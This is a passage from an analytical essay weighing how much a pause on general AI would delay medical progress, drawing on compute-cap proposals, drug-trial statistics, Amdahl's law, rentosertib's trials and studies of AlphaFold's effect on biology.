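How much a limit would slow biology depends on whether biologists need bigger models. Villalobos and Atanasov, who track more than 360 biology models for Epoch AI, found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a notable slowdown afterwards. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised biology models. If the largest are near 10²⁴ FLOP, most specialised tools should fit under even the treaty's limit. Ali Madani, who runs the protein-design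 company Profluent, told Fortune (2025) that progress in his field depends mostly on training data and that companies are nowhere near running out of it, though he has a commercial interest in that being true. Even if he is right, a limit could still do harm, because training on ten times as much data takes ten times as much compute unless the model shrinks.

### The case that tools are enough

Aguirre argues that Tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Like 80,000 Hours, he thinks existing models have plenty of unused potential, and he quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could drive 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained a larger one. Aguirre adds that some of the most capable scientific systems are narrow and need little compute. He would rather give better tools to the biologists and chemists medicine already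 has than build a million artificial scientists.

The history of technology gives some support for this, because nearly all technical progress so far has come from machines with a particular purpose. For example, planes and cars are separate machines, and nobody needed one vehicle that could do both jobs. But the people who invented those machines are general intelligences. The history is therefore good evidence that humans with specialised tools can keep making progress, but we can't learn much from it about how much faster general AI would be, especially if it could develop each new tool itself.

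Aguirre writes that his plan would take longer to reach immortality and to cure all diseases, and he calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because a cure is of little use if AI leads to a global war or the collapse of society. In terms of the delay formula, he accepts that D is above zero, and his claim about "almost everything" implies that coverage is high. He doesn't estimate either.

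Aguirre also considers that general AI might have some enormous benefit that tools can't match. In that case, he says, humanity can wait until general AI is safe, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefit. That is reasonable for a short wait. But at Bostrom's rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait, or nearly 8% of the world's population, and close to a quarter would die over thirty years. On Bostrom's assumptions, many of them could have lived much longer. Aguirre could reply that a rushed superintelligence might kill everyone, but his argument would then depend on the size of that risk rather than on tools being nearly as good.

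### Benefits that nobody can list

Coverage can look higher than it is when it is estimated from a list of benefits. A specialised programme could pursue almost any benefit of general AI that people can name, such as a better battery or a treatment for Parkinson's disease. But people can only name what they can already imagine, and researchers tend to be working on those things already. The physicists who built the first lasers in 1960 could not have listed all the uses of lasers, which now include eye surgery and supermarket scanners. General AI might produce benefits that are just as hard to foresee, and an estimate based on a list would leave them out.

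One can account for the missing benefits by guessing their value. Suppose narrower programmes cover 80% of the benefits on the list, and general AI would also bring unlisted benefits worth half as much as the whole list, none of which the narrower programmes would provide. Overall coverage then falls to 53%, and the average delay in the main example rises from 3.6 years to 4.1. No data support this guess, and a guess ten times larger would be hard to refute.

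This objection has limits. Narrower research also produces surprises, so it is unfair to assume that all the unlisted benefits belong to general AI. General AI could also cause unforeseen harm. A temporary policy would delay the unlisted benefits by Δ, not destroy them. The objection is a good reason to distrust any coverage figure close to 100%, but it doesn't establish the right figure.

### Tools that become more general

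A more practical worry is that useful tools may not stay narrow. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of autonomy, generality and intelligence tends to increase the other two. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with little ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

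Engineers might want a more general system than they planned for, even for a task that looks narrow, such as driving. Fairly small systems can drive well most of the time, but Aguirre notes that a car needs broad knowledge of the world to become reliable enough for public roads. The same could be true in medicine, where a program that designs molecules can be narrow, but predicting how a drug will affect an elderly patient with three other illnesses may require knowledge of most of human biology, and perhaps of how patients behave.

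The kind of generality that developers add matters. A DNA model that learns about more species and more kinds of molecule becomes more general within biology, but it doesn't get much closer to doing a lawyer's job. A language model does get closer to doing such jobs as it learns to run experiments, write software and order supplies. The worry is therefore much more serious for co-scientists than for models like Evo 2. If a co-scientist became general enough, regulators would have to either stop it, which would push back N, or allow it, which would mean the policy was no longer delaying general AI.

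### Designs between tools and general AI

Some researchers want to keep the breadth of general AI while removing what makes it dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but would not pursue goals of its own or act in the world. If it worked, its coverage could be very high, because scientists could ask it about any disease. It would be less independent than AlphaFold, because building it would probably take much of the same compute and research as general AI.

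Under Aguirre's rules, a Scientist AI would count as general and intelligent but not autonomous. Developers could build it below the compute cap if they registered it and passed the safety audit. The draft treaty would probably prevent its development, because the treaty restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems. A government that adopted the treaty could not then present Scientist AI as the way to get the cures.

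Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes a different arrangement called Comprehensive AI Services. Many separate systems each do a limited job, and together they can do most of what a general AI could. One might search the literature, another design molecules and a third plan experiments, while people decide what to work on. Aguirre likes this approach because humans can monitor what passes between the parts. He admits it may take more engineering than training a single large network, but hopes compute limits would make it the more practical choice.

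The draft treaty limits each training run separately, so developers could build such a collection from any number of small models, unless regulators decided that the combination was itself a step towards superintelligence. Aguirre would instead add up all the compute behind an output, including the training of every model that contributed to it. His cap would allow a collection of about 450 models the size of Evo 2.

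## Which stages of research more intelligence can shorten

A new drug usually starts with a target, a protein or other molecule that is involved in the disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes how the target behaves, improve it over many rounds, and test it in cells and animals. If it still looks promising, the company asks permission to test it in people. General AI might do much of this early work far faster than human scientists, but patients would still have to take the drug long enough to show whether it helps. The gap between N and G, the dates when the narrower and general routes would deliver, therefore depends on which stages take up the time.

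### From target to patient

Trials in people come in three phases. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe. Phase II tests whether it has any effect on patients' disease, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. According to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the data cover 10,954 programmes, each for one drug and one disease.

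| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs left from 1,000 entering Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 67 |

About one drug in fifteen that enters Phase I reaches the market. The usual rule of thumb is 10%, but Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues criticise the studies behind that figure for covering short periods and for biases in how they combined the phases (*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, 2025).

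Some of these drugs might have worked. Norstella attributes part of the failure rate to crowded fields, where companies drop a drug that is neither the first nor the best of its kind. Companies also stop developing weak drugs earlier than they used to, because they can measure biological markers in Phase I. This lowers the success rate but avoids larger trials.

Clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. Part of the 10 years is idle time between trials, which grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

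### What faster discovery can save

As an illustration in round numbers, a drug might need 5 years of discovery, 8 of trials and 2 of approval and manufacture, or 15 years in all. A specialised tool that made discovery ten times faster would cut that stage to half a year and the whole project to 10.5 years. If general AI made discovery instantaneous, the project would still take 10 years.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a stage takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

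$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Discovery takes a third of the total time here, so making it ten times faster would make the whole project 1.43 times faster. Even infinitely fast discovery would make the project only 1.5 times faster.

On these numbers, if both were available today, the drug would take 10.5 years with a good narrow tool (N) and 10 with general AI (G), so postponing general AI by five years would delay the drug by only six months. If general AI is still three years away, the narrow tool delivers the drug first and the postponement causes no delay.

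The gap is small only if the narrow tool is good. A tool that only doubled the speed of discovery would deliver the drug two and a half years later than a general AI that made discovery instantaneous. But no system could make discovery instantaneous, because discovery includes experiments on cells and animals that take a fixed time. If those experiments take 2 of the 5 years, even general AI can't finish the project in less than 12 years.

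The economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about research fields and whole economies. He calls the slow but necessary tasks weak links. If AI could instantly do the tasks that take up 90% of researchers' time and left the rest unchanged, research would become ten times faster, and further improvements to the automated tasks would add nothing. Moving people and money to the weak links helps somewhat. A drug company that no longer had to pay for discovery could open more trial sites and enrol patients sooner, but it couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow each patient for five years.

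### Most of the time goes on drugs that fail

The 15-year project includes no failed drug candidates. Suppose a company tests candidates for a disease one after another until one succeeds, and each failure takes four years of trials to detect. Failures add an average of 36 years if 10% of candidates succeed (nine failures), and four years if 50% succeed (one failure). The table shows the average time until patients have a drug, assuming the discovery stage supplies all the candidates.

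| Discovery stage | 10% of candidates succeed | 50% of candidates succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 51 years | 19 years |
| Ten times faster | 46.5 years | 14.5 years |
| Instantaneous | 46 years | 14 years |

Raising the success rate saves 32 years in this example, while instant discovery saves 5. General AI might therefore matter much more for choosing the right drugs than for designing them quickly.

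Because different companies test many candidates at the same time, a better success rate would save fewer years than the table suggests, but it would still avoid many trials. For a 90% chance of at least one success, a field needs 22 independent candidates if each has a 10% chance, but only 4 if each has a 50% chance. According to ProMarket, trials and their failures, rather than discovery, make up most of the roughly $2.6 billion cost of a new drug.

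Drug developers have plenty of room to make better choices. *Need for NAMs* (2026), a review, collected failure rates from 25 publications, with data going back to 1963. *Six decades of evidence* (2026), the review team's reply to a critic, Groenen, puts the failure rate at between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s. The team attributes about 77% of the reported failures to biological causes, while Groenen gives more weight to economics and to companies' decisions about how to develop a drug. If Groenen is right, a system that understood biology perfectly would prevent fewer failures than the 77% figure suggests.

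So far, AI seems to have improved the success rate only in Phase I. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' programmes that used AI with similar ones that didn't. The programmes with AI passed Phase I 75% of the time, much more often than the others, but the two groups did about equally well in Phase II. The sample was fairly small. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) describes an earlier analysis with the same pattern and suggests that it arises because Phase I chiefly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the hypothesis that acting on the molecule's target will help patients.

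If 75% of drugs passed Phase I and the other rates stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to only 10.6%. For the overall rate to reach 50%, drugs would need about an 82% chance of passing each of the three phases. The largest group of programmes in Roland's comparison used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target already known to biologists. Fewer used it to find the target, so the comparison is a weak test of whether AI can choose better targets.

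### Shorter trials

Better drugs might also need shorter trials. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, because detecting a few extra months of life takes a huge study. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth of the patients, so a trial that now takes 16 months to fill could fill in less than two. Amodei cites the COVID vaccines, which won approval in nine months. He thinks delays of about a year from start to finish are compatible with very fast progress in medicine.

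Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that a drug's chance of success doesn't determine how long its trial takes. Her main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Scientists can reproduce the disease in rats by removing the animals' ovaries, and results in these rats predict human results unusually well. Osteoporosis drugs pass Phase III 83.7% of the time, compared with about 58% for the average drug. Yet a Phase III trial for osteoporosis typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people and follows them for three to five years, because researchers must wait until enough of them have broken a bone. Each trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

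Teslo's example doesn't fully answer Amodei, because a trial of a far better drug would need fewer fractures to show that the drug works. She acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug does overwhelmingly well. But even if a drug prevented every fracture, researchers would have to wait for some to occur in the comparison group. A treatment for ageing would be even harder to test, because the most important outcome is how long people live.

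Researchers could save more time with a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as bone density that predicts the outcome patients care about and changes much sooner. AI could help find such measurements, but Teslo thinks the main obstacles are institutional. Qualifying bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, which she blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process.

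In the 15-year project, shorter trials would leave the gap between the general and narrower routes unchanged, but they narrow it once failures are counted. If a company could recognise each failure after one year instead of four, a 10% success rate would add only 8 years compared with a 50% rate, instead of 32. A government that wanted to slow general AI could therefore reduce the delay for patients by speeding up trials, since narrower research could then get through its failures faster.

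### A century of biology in a decade

In his essay, Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks how much such intelligence would add when other things are scarce, and lists five limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He expects these to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, as it finds ways around some of them. For example, AI might develop experiments in cells that replace slower ones in animals.

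Amodei's optimism about biology is based on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. One of his examples is CRISPR, which comes from the immune systems of bacteria. Biologists first noticed it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which Amodei takes as a sign of skill. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them at the same time.

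He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could fit a century into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

CRISPR is good evidence that a valuable idea can go unnoticed for decades. The repeated success of a few scientists is weaker evidence, because famous scientists also get more money, staff and equipment. Amodei describes his predictions as guesses, and AI companies have yet to confirm them. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, he accepts the criticism that AI companies haven't delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

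Amdahl's law applies to the length of a single project, so it doesn't refute Amodei's prediction about how much a whole field would achieve. If biologists had ten times as many good ideas, ten times as many treatments could eventually reach patients each year, even if each treatment took as long as before. That would require about ten times as many trial places unless fewer drugs failed. With the present number of trials, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% would give five times as many successes.

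Slow trials also matter less when human researchers would take very long to find a cure without general AI. Suppose they would cure cancer in 2200, general AI arrives in 2035, and testing and distribution take five years. Patients would then have the cure in 2040, 160 years sooner. If testing and distribution took 25 years, they would still have it in 2060. In both cases, postponing general AI by five years would delay the cure by five years. People who make this argument add that general AI might also shorten testing and distribution, by finding reliable ways to test drugs without human trials or by planning production and transport in great detail.

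The weak point is the date of 2200, which is a reasonable guess for almost eliminating cancer at the present pace but far too late for a large improvement. Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades. If that continued, they would fall by 10% in about five years and by half in about 34, but the 95% reduction he thinks possible with AI would take about 148 years, until the 2170s. This projection is crude, partly because much of the past decline came from people giving up smoking.

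### Data, complexity and incentives

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that a lack of intelligence isn't holding medicine back. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, but she sees no matching increase in drug approvals. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, was about 20% around the time of his diagnosis and is now 21.9%. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she says there are already more scientists than anyone can supply with laboratory space and equipment.

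Javorsky thinks biology is a much harder subject for AI than chess or physics because it has no complete set of rules to reason from. Researchers have to measure what happens in the body, and existing measurements are often poor. In her summary of the essay, she notes that electronic health records were designed for billing rather than biology, and that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. Cancer also varies from patient to patient and even within one tumour. She rejects the COVID vaccines as a guide to how fast trials can be, because COVID runs its course in about two weeks and chronic diseases take decades.

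Money is another obstacle. Researchers validated the AI-discovered antibiotic halicin in 2020, but patients still can't get it, which Javorsky blames on the poor profits from antibiotics. A more intelligent system could discover better antibiotics, but they could fail to reach patients for the same reason.

Her evidence on knowledge is less convincing. The doubling times measure the amount of medical information, not how well anyone understands it. If scientists have too much to read, that is a reason to expect more from a system that can read all of it. The summary also calls cancer mortality "largely flat", which is hard to reconcile with the 2% annual decline that Amodei cites. Age-adjusted cancer death rates in the United States have fallen since the early 1990s.

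The argument about data is stronger, but Amodei anticipates it. He says it is a mistake to think of AI only as a way to analyse existing data. He expects it to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents better ways to measure things. General AI could then repeat a doubtful experiment instead of learning from a false result. A specialised model with a fixed set of training data can't repeat the experiment itself, though the scientists who use it can. Javorsky would presumably reply that somebody still has to pay for the laboratories and recruit the patients.

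She supports specialised AI for finding targets, designing drugs, predicting toxicity and running trials. Her plan also includes large studies of healthy people, payment for cures that work and better surrogate markers. She calls validating such markers "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine". If she is right, more intelligence might help solve at least one of the main obstacles.

### Help with work at the bench

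Language models that can answer many biology questions may still be of little help to someone doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet but not AI, while the others could use both the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in how to do the laboratory work.

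The main test combined three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that gene therapy often uses. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

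In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People in the AI group also got further through the individual steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

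The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the main test. Actual success rates were lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models were also from mid-2025. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and companies have since released much stronger models.

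Hong and colleagues studied beginners, who may not notice when a model is wrong, so we can't infer from their results how much AI would help a trained biologist or whether it would choose better experiments. The results do support Javorsky's doubts about whether performance on written tests carries over to practical work. But some of the difficulties had little to do with manual skill, because in the DNA task the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Smarter models could correct those mistakes, although they couldn't make cells grow faster.

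### How far apart the two routes would be

If trials take most of the time and both routes choose equally good drugs, N and G are close together. In the 15-year project, even a very long postponement of general AI would delay the treatment by at most half a year.

General AI can be decades faster than a narrow route if it is much better at choosing drugs. If researchers test one candidate at a time, a narrow route with fast discovery and a 10% success rate would take 46.5 years, while general AI with a 50% success rate would take 14. Postponing general AI by five years would then delay treatment by the full five years. If specialised tools also reached a 50% success rate, the gap between the two routes would shrink to half a year. The size of the gap therefore depends largely on whether researchers using narrower methods can learn which drug targets matter in people.

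Amodei's prediction also implies a large gap for most diseases. Let x be the number of years that narrower research would still need for a treatment when general AI arrives. If general AI works ten times as fast, it needs only x/10 years, so

$$N-G = x-\frac{x}{10}=0.9x$$

Postponing general AI by five years delays a treatment by the full five years if this gap is at least five years. That is the case for any treatment that narrower research would still need about five and a half years or more to find. If specialised AI doubled the speed of narrower research from that point on, the threshold would rise to twelve and a half years of research at the original speed.

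On Javorsky's view, N and G are both later than AI companies expect, and close together. General AI would depend on the same measurements, trials and changes in how drug companies make money as narrower research. Patients would lose little if general AI were slowed, and her reforms would help them whichever route found the treatment.

The gap between the two routes probably varies widely by disease. It should be small for osteoporosis, because scientists can already predict fairly well which drugs will work, and trials on either route would take years to record enough fractures. In Alzheimer's disease, nobody is sure which targets matter. If general AI could find them and narrower research couldn't, patients would wait for as long as the policy postponed general AI.

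## What narrower AI has delivered in medicine

A few drugs designed with specialised AI have reached late trials. Their results are some of the best evidence on N, the date when the narrower route would deliver a treatment. This evidence is always somewhat out of date, because any drug in a large trial today was designed with software that is now several years old.

### Approved drugs

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with simulations of the physics of molecules, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. That disagreement affects estimates of how much AI speeds up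 discovery but not N, because the narrower route also includes drugs that chemists find without AI.

China's regulator has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19, the state-run Global Times reports in *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. Its developers at Westlake University used a laboratory screening method to narrow 49 billion compounds to just over 100, and an AI model cut these to nine in a few days. Six of the nine performed well in tests. At this stage, AI mainly spared the chemists from testing about 90 molecules. The developers say it also helped them improve the chosen molecule over the next two years.

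The university reports that the candidate went from discovery to the end of its trials in three and a half years. That is fast, but trials for an illness as brief as COVID can be short. Pfizer's Paxlovid received emergency authorisation in the United States at the end of 2021, less than two years after the pandemic began. There is little reason to think AI brought patients a COVID treatment sooner than they would have had one otherwise.

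### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is further from approval than zasocitinib, but AI played a larger part in its discovery. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, used one AI system to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, by the company's scientists, describes the early work, which took about 18 months from discovering the target to choosing a candidate for safety testing. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, says traditional methods would have taken three to four years, which would mean AI saved one and a half to two and a half years. This comparison is rough because nobody ran the same search without AI. *AI Meets IPF*, also by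 company scientists, reports that it took 30 months to get from the start of a project to the first test in people.

*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design of the first trial in patients, a Phase IIa trial (a small, early version of Phase II). Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to take 30 mg of the drug once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or a placebo for 12 weeks. All could continue their usual medicines. The trial was designed to check the drug's safety. Patients tolerated the drug fairly well, though there were rare problems such as liver damage and diarrhoea.

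In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs, which usually declines as the disease gets worse. In the group that took 60 mg once a day, it rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. In the placebo group, it fell by 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6). The effect on quality of life was unclear, although patients on 60 mg reported that their coughing improved.

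The difference between these two groups is about 119 ml. Each group had only about 18 patients, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% range for the difference of about −10 to 250 ml, so the benefit could be large or nonexistent. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the true effect.

Other drugs have produced similar early signals. *ERS Congress 2025*, a conference review, reports that patients taking buloxibutid gained 23 ml of lung capacity over 36 weeks, while the comparison group lost 114 ml. Patients on zelasudil lost 50 ml, compared with 100 ml on placebo. The review doesn't present either drug as an AI discovery. Doctors can already prescribe nintedanib, pirfenidone and nerandomilast, which all slow the disease, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling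 in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Rentosertib would help patients most if it could reverse some of the damage. The rise in lung capacity might suggest that it can, but twelve weeks is too short to know.

Insilico began the Phase III trial in 2026, and the first patient took the drug in September. The trial aims to enrol 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). It will run at 47 centres in China and mainly measure how much lung capacity patients lose in a year (Excélsior, *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*). Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after Phase III began if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). That would be in late 2029 or 2030, and approval in other countries might take longer.

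This last stage should take longer than the 30 months from the start of the project to the first test in people. AI hasn't obviously shortened it, since any drug for this disease would need a similar trial. So AI brings approval forward by no more than the time it saved before trials, perhaps two years. That would matter a great deal to patients who are dying now. But if every narrower project finished two years sooner, the expected delay in benefits from postponing general AI would fall only from 3.2 years to 3.0 in the main example.

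Teams working on newer projects claim larger time savings. In April 2026, Insilico's team in Abu Dhabi announced a cancer drug candidate, ISM0387, which it had taken from design to selection in under 12 months. Researchers have so far tested it only in cells and animals. Khaleej Times' *UAE develops first AI-discovered drug candidate in less than 12 months* (2026) nevertheless compares this time with the ten years or more that conventional development can take to bring a drug to market. A fairer comparison is with the early discovery stage, which the team says it finished in about six months instead of the usual four years or more. Neither figure comes from an independent check.

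### Success rates in trials

AI would bring treatments forward much more if it reduced drug failures. Companies built around AI have advanced 45% of their drugs past Phase II, compared with 29% for the whole industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. This looks like the first sign that AI can choose better targets, because most drugs with the wrong target fail in Phase II.

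The 45% calls for caution, partly because it comes from limited data. If it were based on 20 drugs, for example, the 95% range would run from about 26% to 66%, which includes the industry's usual rate. Company size is another reason for caution. After a disappointing trial, a large company can drop the drug and work on another, while a company with only one or two drugs has a strong reason to continue. Roland's comparison for IQVIA avoided part of this problem by matching similar small companies, and it found an improvement only in Phase I.

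Singh judged in February 2026 that AI could speed up early discovery but had not yet raised clinical success rates. Drug companies seem cautious too. In several partnerships with announced values of more than $5 billion, they paid only 2% of the total upfront, and the rest depended on later results.

If AI really does improve pass rates, the gain would be important. The table combines the industry's usual pass rates with the higher rates reported for AI, but keeps the usual rates for Phase III and regulatory review. The last column applies each success rate to the main example, assuming that the narrower route tests the same number of drugs each year and that its yearly chance of success rises in proportion to the success rate.

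| Share passing Phase I | Share passing Phase II | Share reaching the market | Expected delay from a five-year postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (usual) | 28% (usual) | 6.7% | 3.2 years |
| 75% | 28% (usual) | 10.6% | 2.5 years |
| 47% (usual) | 45% | 10.7% | 2.5 years |
| 75% | 45% | 17.1% | 1.7 years |

If both improvements are real and apply to the same drugs, together they reduce the expected delay by about a year and a half, compared with about two months from saving two years of discovery. The Phase I improvement has better support because it appears in a comparison of similar companies.

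### AlphaFold's effect on biology

The evidence on AlphaFold is better because most scientists got access to its second version, AlphaFold 2, at the same time, in July 2021, and public databases record what they did next. Before then, determining one protein's structure usually took months or years and could cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold predicts most structures at almost no cost. If not knowing proteins' structures was what held back new treatments, there should be signs of faster progress by now.

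Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, measured how much of each of about 530,000 proteins AlphaFold could predict with high confidence. They compared laboratory work on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins before and after AlphaFold's release. For a protein that AlphaFold could predict fully, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41%. The increase came from further work on proteins that scientists had already studied. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise, and structures with entirely new shapes became less common.

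*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that the total number of experimental structures across the whole field had barely changed. The two results can both be right. Suppose laboratories solve 100 structures a year for well-predicted proteins and 100 for poorly predicted ones. If they switch 17 from the second group to the first, the numbers become 117 and 83. The first group has then risen by 41% relative to the second, but the total is still 200. Hill and Stein also cite work by Qian suggesting that researchers are instead moving away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, and economists haven't settled the question.

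Hill and Stein then asked whether AlphaFold had affected other research on proteins. Only about 8% of the proteins in their data had an experimental structure before the release. For those, a prediction added little, while for the rest it was often the first good model. From 2017 until AlphaFold's release, research on the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and the increase reached 35 to 40% by 2024. It included research on the role of proteins in disease.

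They found no similar rise in early drug research. They counted published experiments that tested whether a small molecule acts on a given protein, one of the first steps towards a drug. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies often keep such experiments secret, so they could have missed some increase.

Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that a structure alone isn't enough. Before a company spends money on a target, it wants evidence from cells and animals that the protein causes the disease. Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of all the useful targets, because as many as 4,500 proteins might be suitable and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. Biologists now seem to be gathering the cell and animal evidence for some of the newly predicted proteins, so drug research may follow. But a drug whose development starts in the late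 2020s would probably not reach patients until the 2040s if it took 15 years, as in the earlier illustration.

A third evaluation is more favourable. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, studied 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than a comparison group in structural biology. Papers linked to AlphaFold were also about twice as likely as other papers in the field to be cited in a clinical article. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes this doubling as evidence of AlphaFold's impact.

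The doubling is weaker evidence than it sounds. It applies to papers, but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no significant increase for the researchers who wrote them or for their laboratories. One possible explanation is that scientists cite AlphaFold in the papers that were already most relevant to medicine. A citation in a clinical article also doesn't mean that a treatment is near. The evaluation tried to match similar researchers, but it couldn't rule out that the most productive ones adopted AlphaFold sooner. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* page, Google DeepMind supported the work, but the lab kept full control of the methods.

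AlphaFold has therefore saved a great deal of time at one step, but nobody has yet shown that it has made a treatment available sooner. It also worked on an unusually suitable problem. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* says that this kind of narrow AI suits a problem that holds up a whole field, has a huge number of possible answers, and comes with enough data to train a model. Protein structure met all three conditions, with the data coming from a public database that scientists had been adding to for decades. Nobody has a comparable database of which drug targets work in people, and predicting that is where narrower tools most need to improve.

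Researchers taking the narrower route may have trouble getting more of the right kind of data. Mohnen and Gans point out that future models will be trained on data from today's experiments. If AlphaFold draws scientists towards familiar proteins, its successors will have less data on unfamiliar ones. However, scientists are now recording more of the shapes a protein can take and more of the ways it binds to other molecules, and drug designers need both.

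A company can also lose interest in a narrow tool. DeepMind broke up its AlphaFold team in 2026. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) reports that John Moult, a specialist in protein prediction, doubts this will slow the field, because other groups now develop their own versions of AlphaFold. This suggests that narrower research can continue without its original developer, at least when the developer has released enough of its work.

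### The enzyme dispute

Developers of general models have begun to claim results in the same field. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running on Claude, its general-purpose model, had found a new enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The company had opened a biology laboratory to see whether general models could speed up such discoveries.

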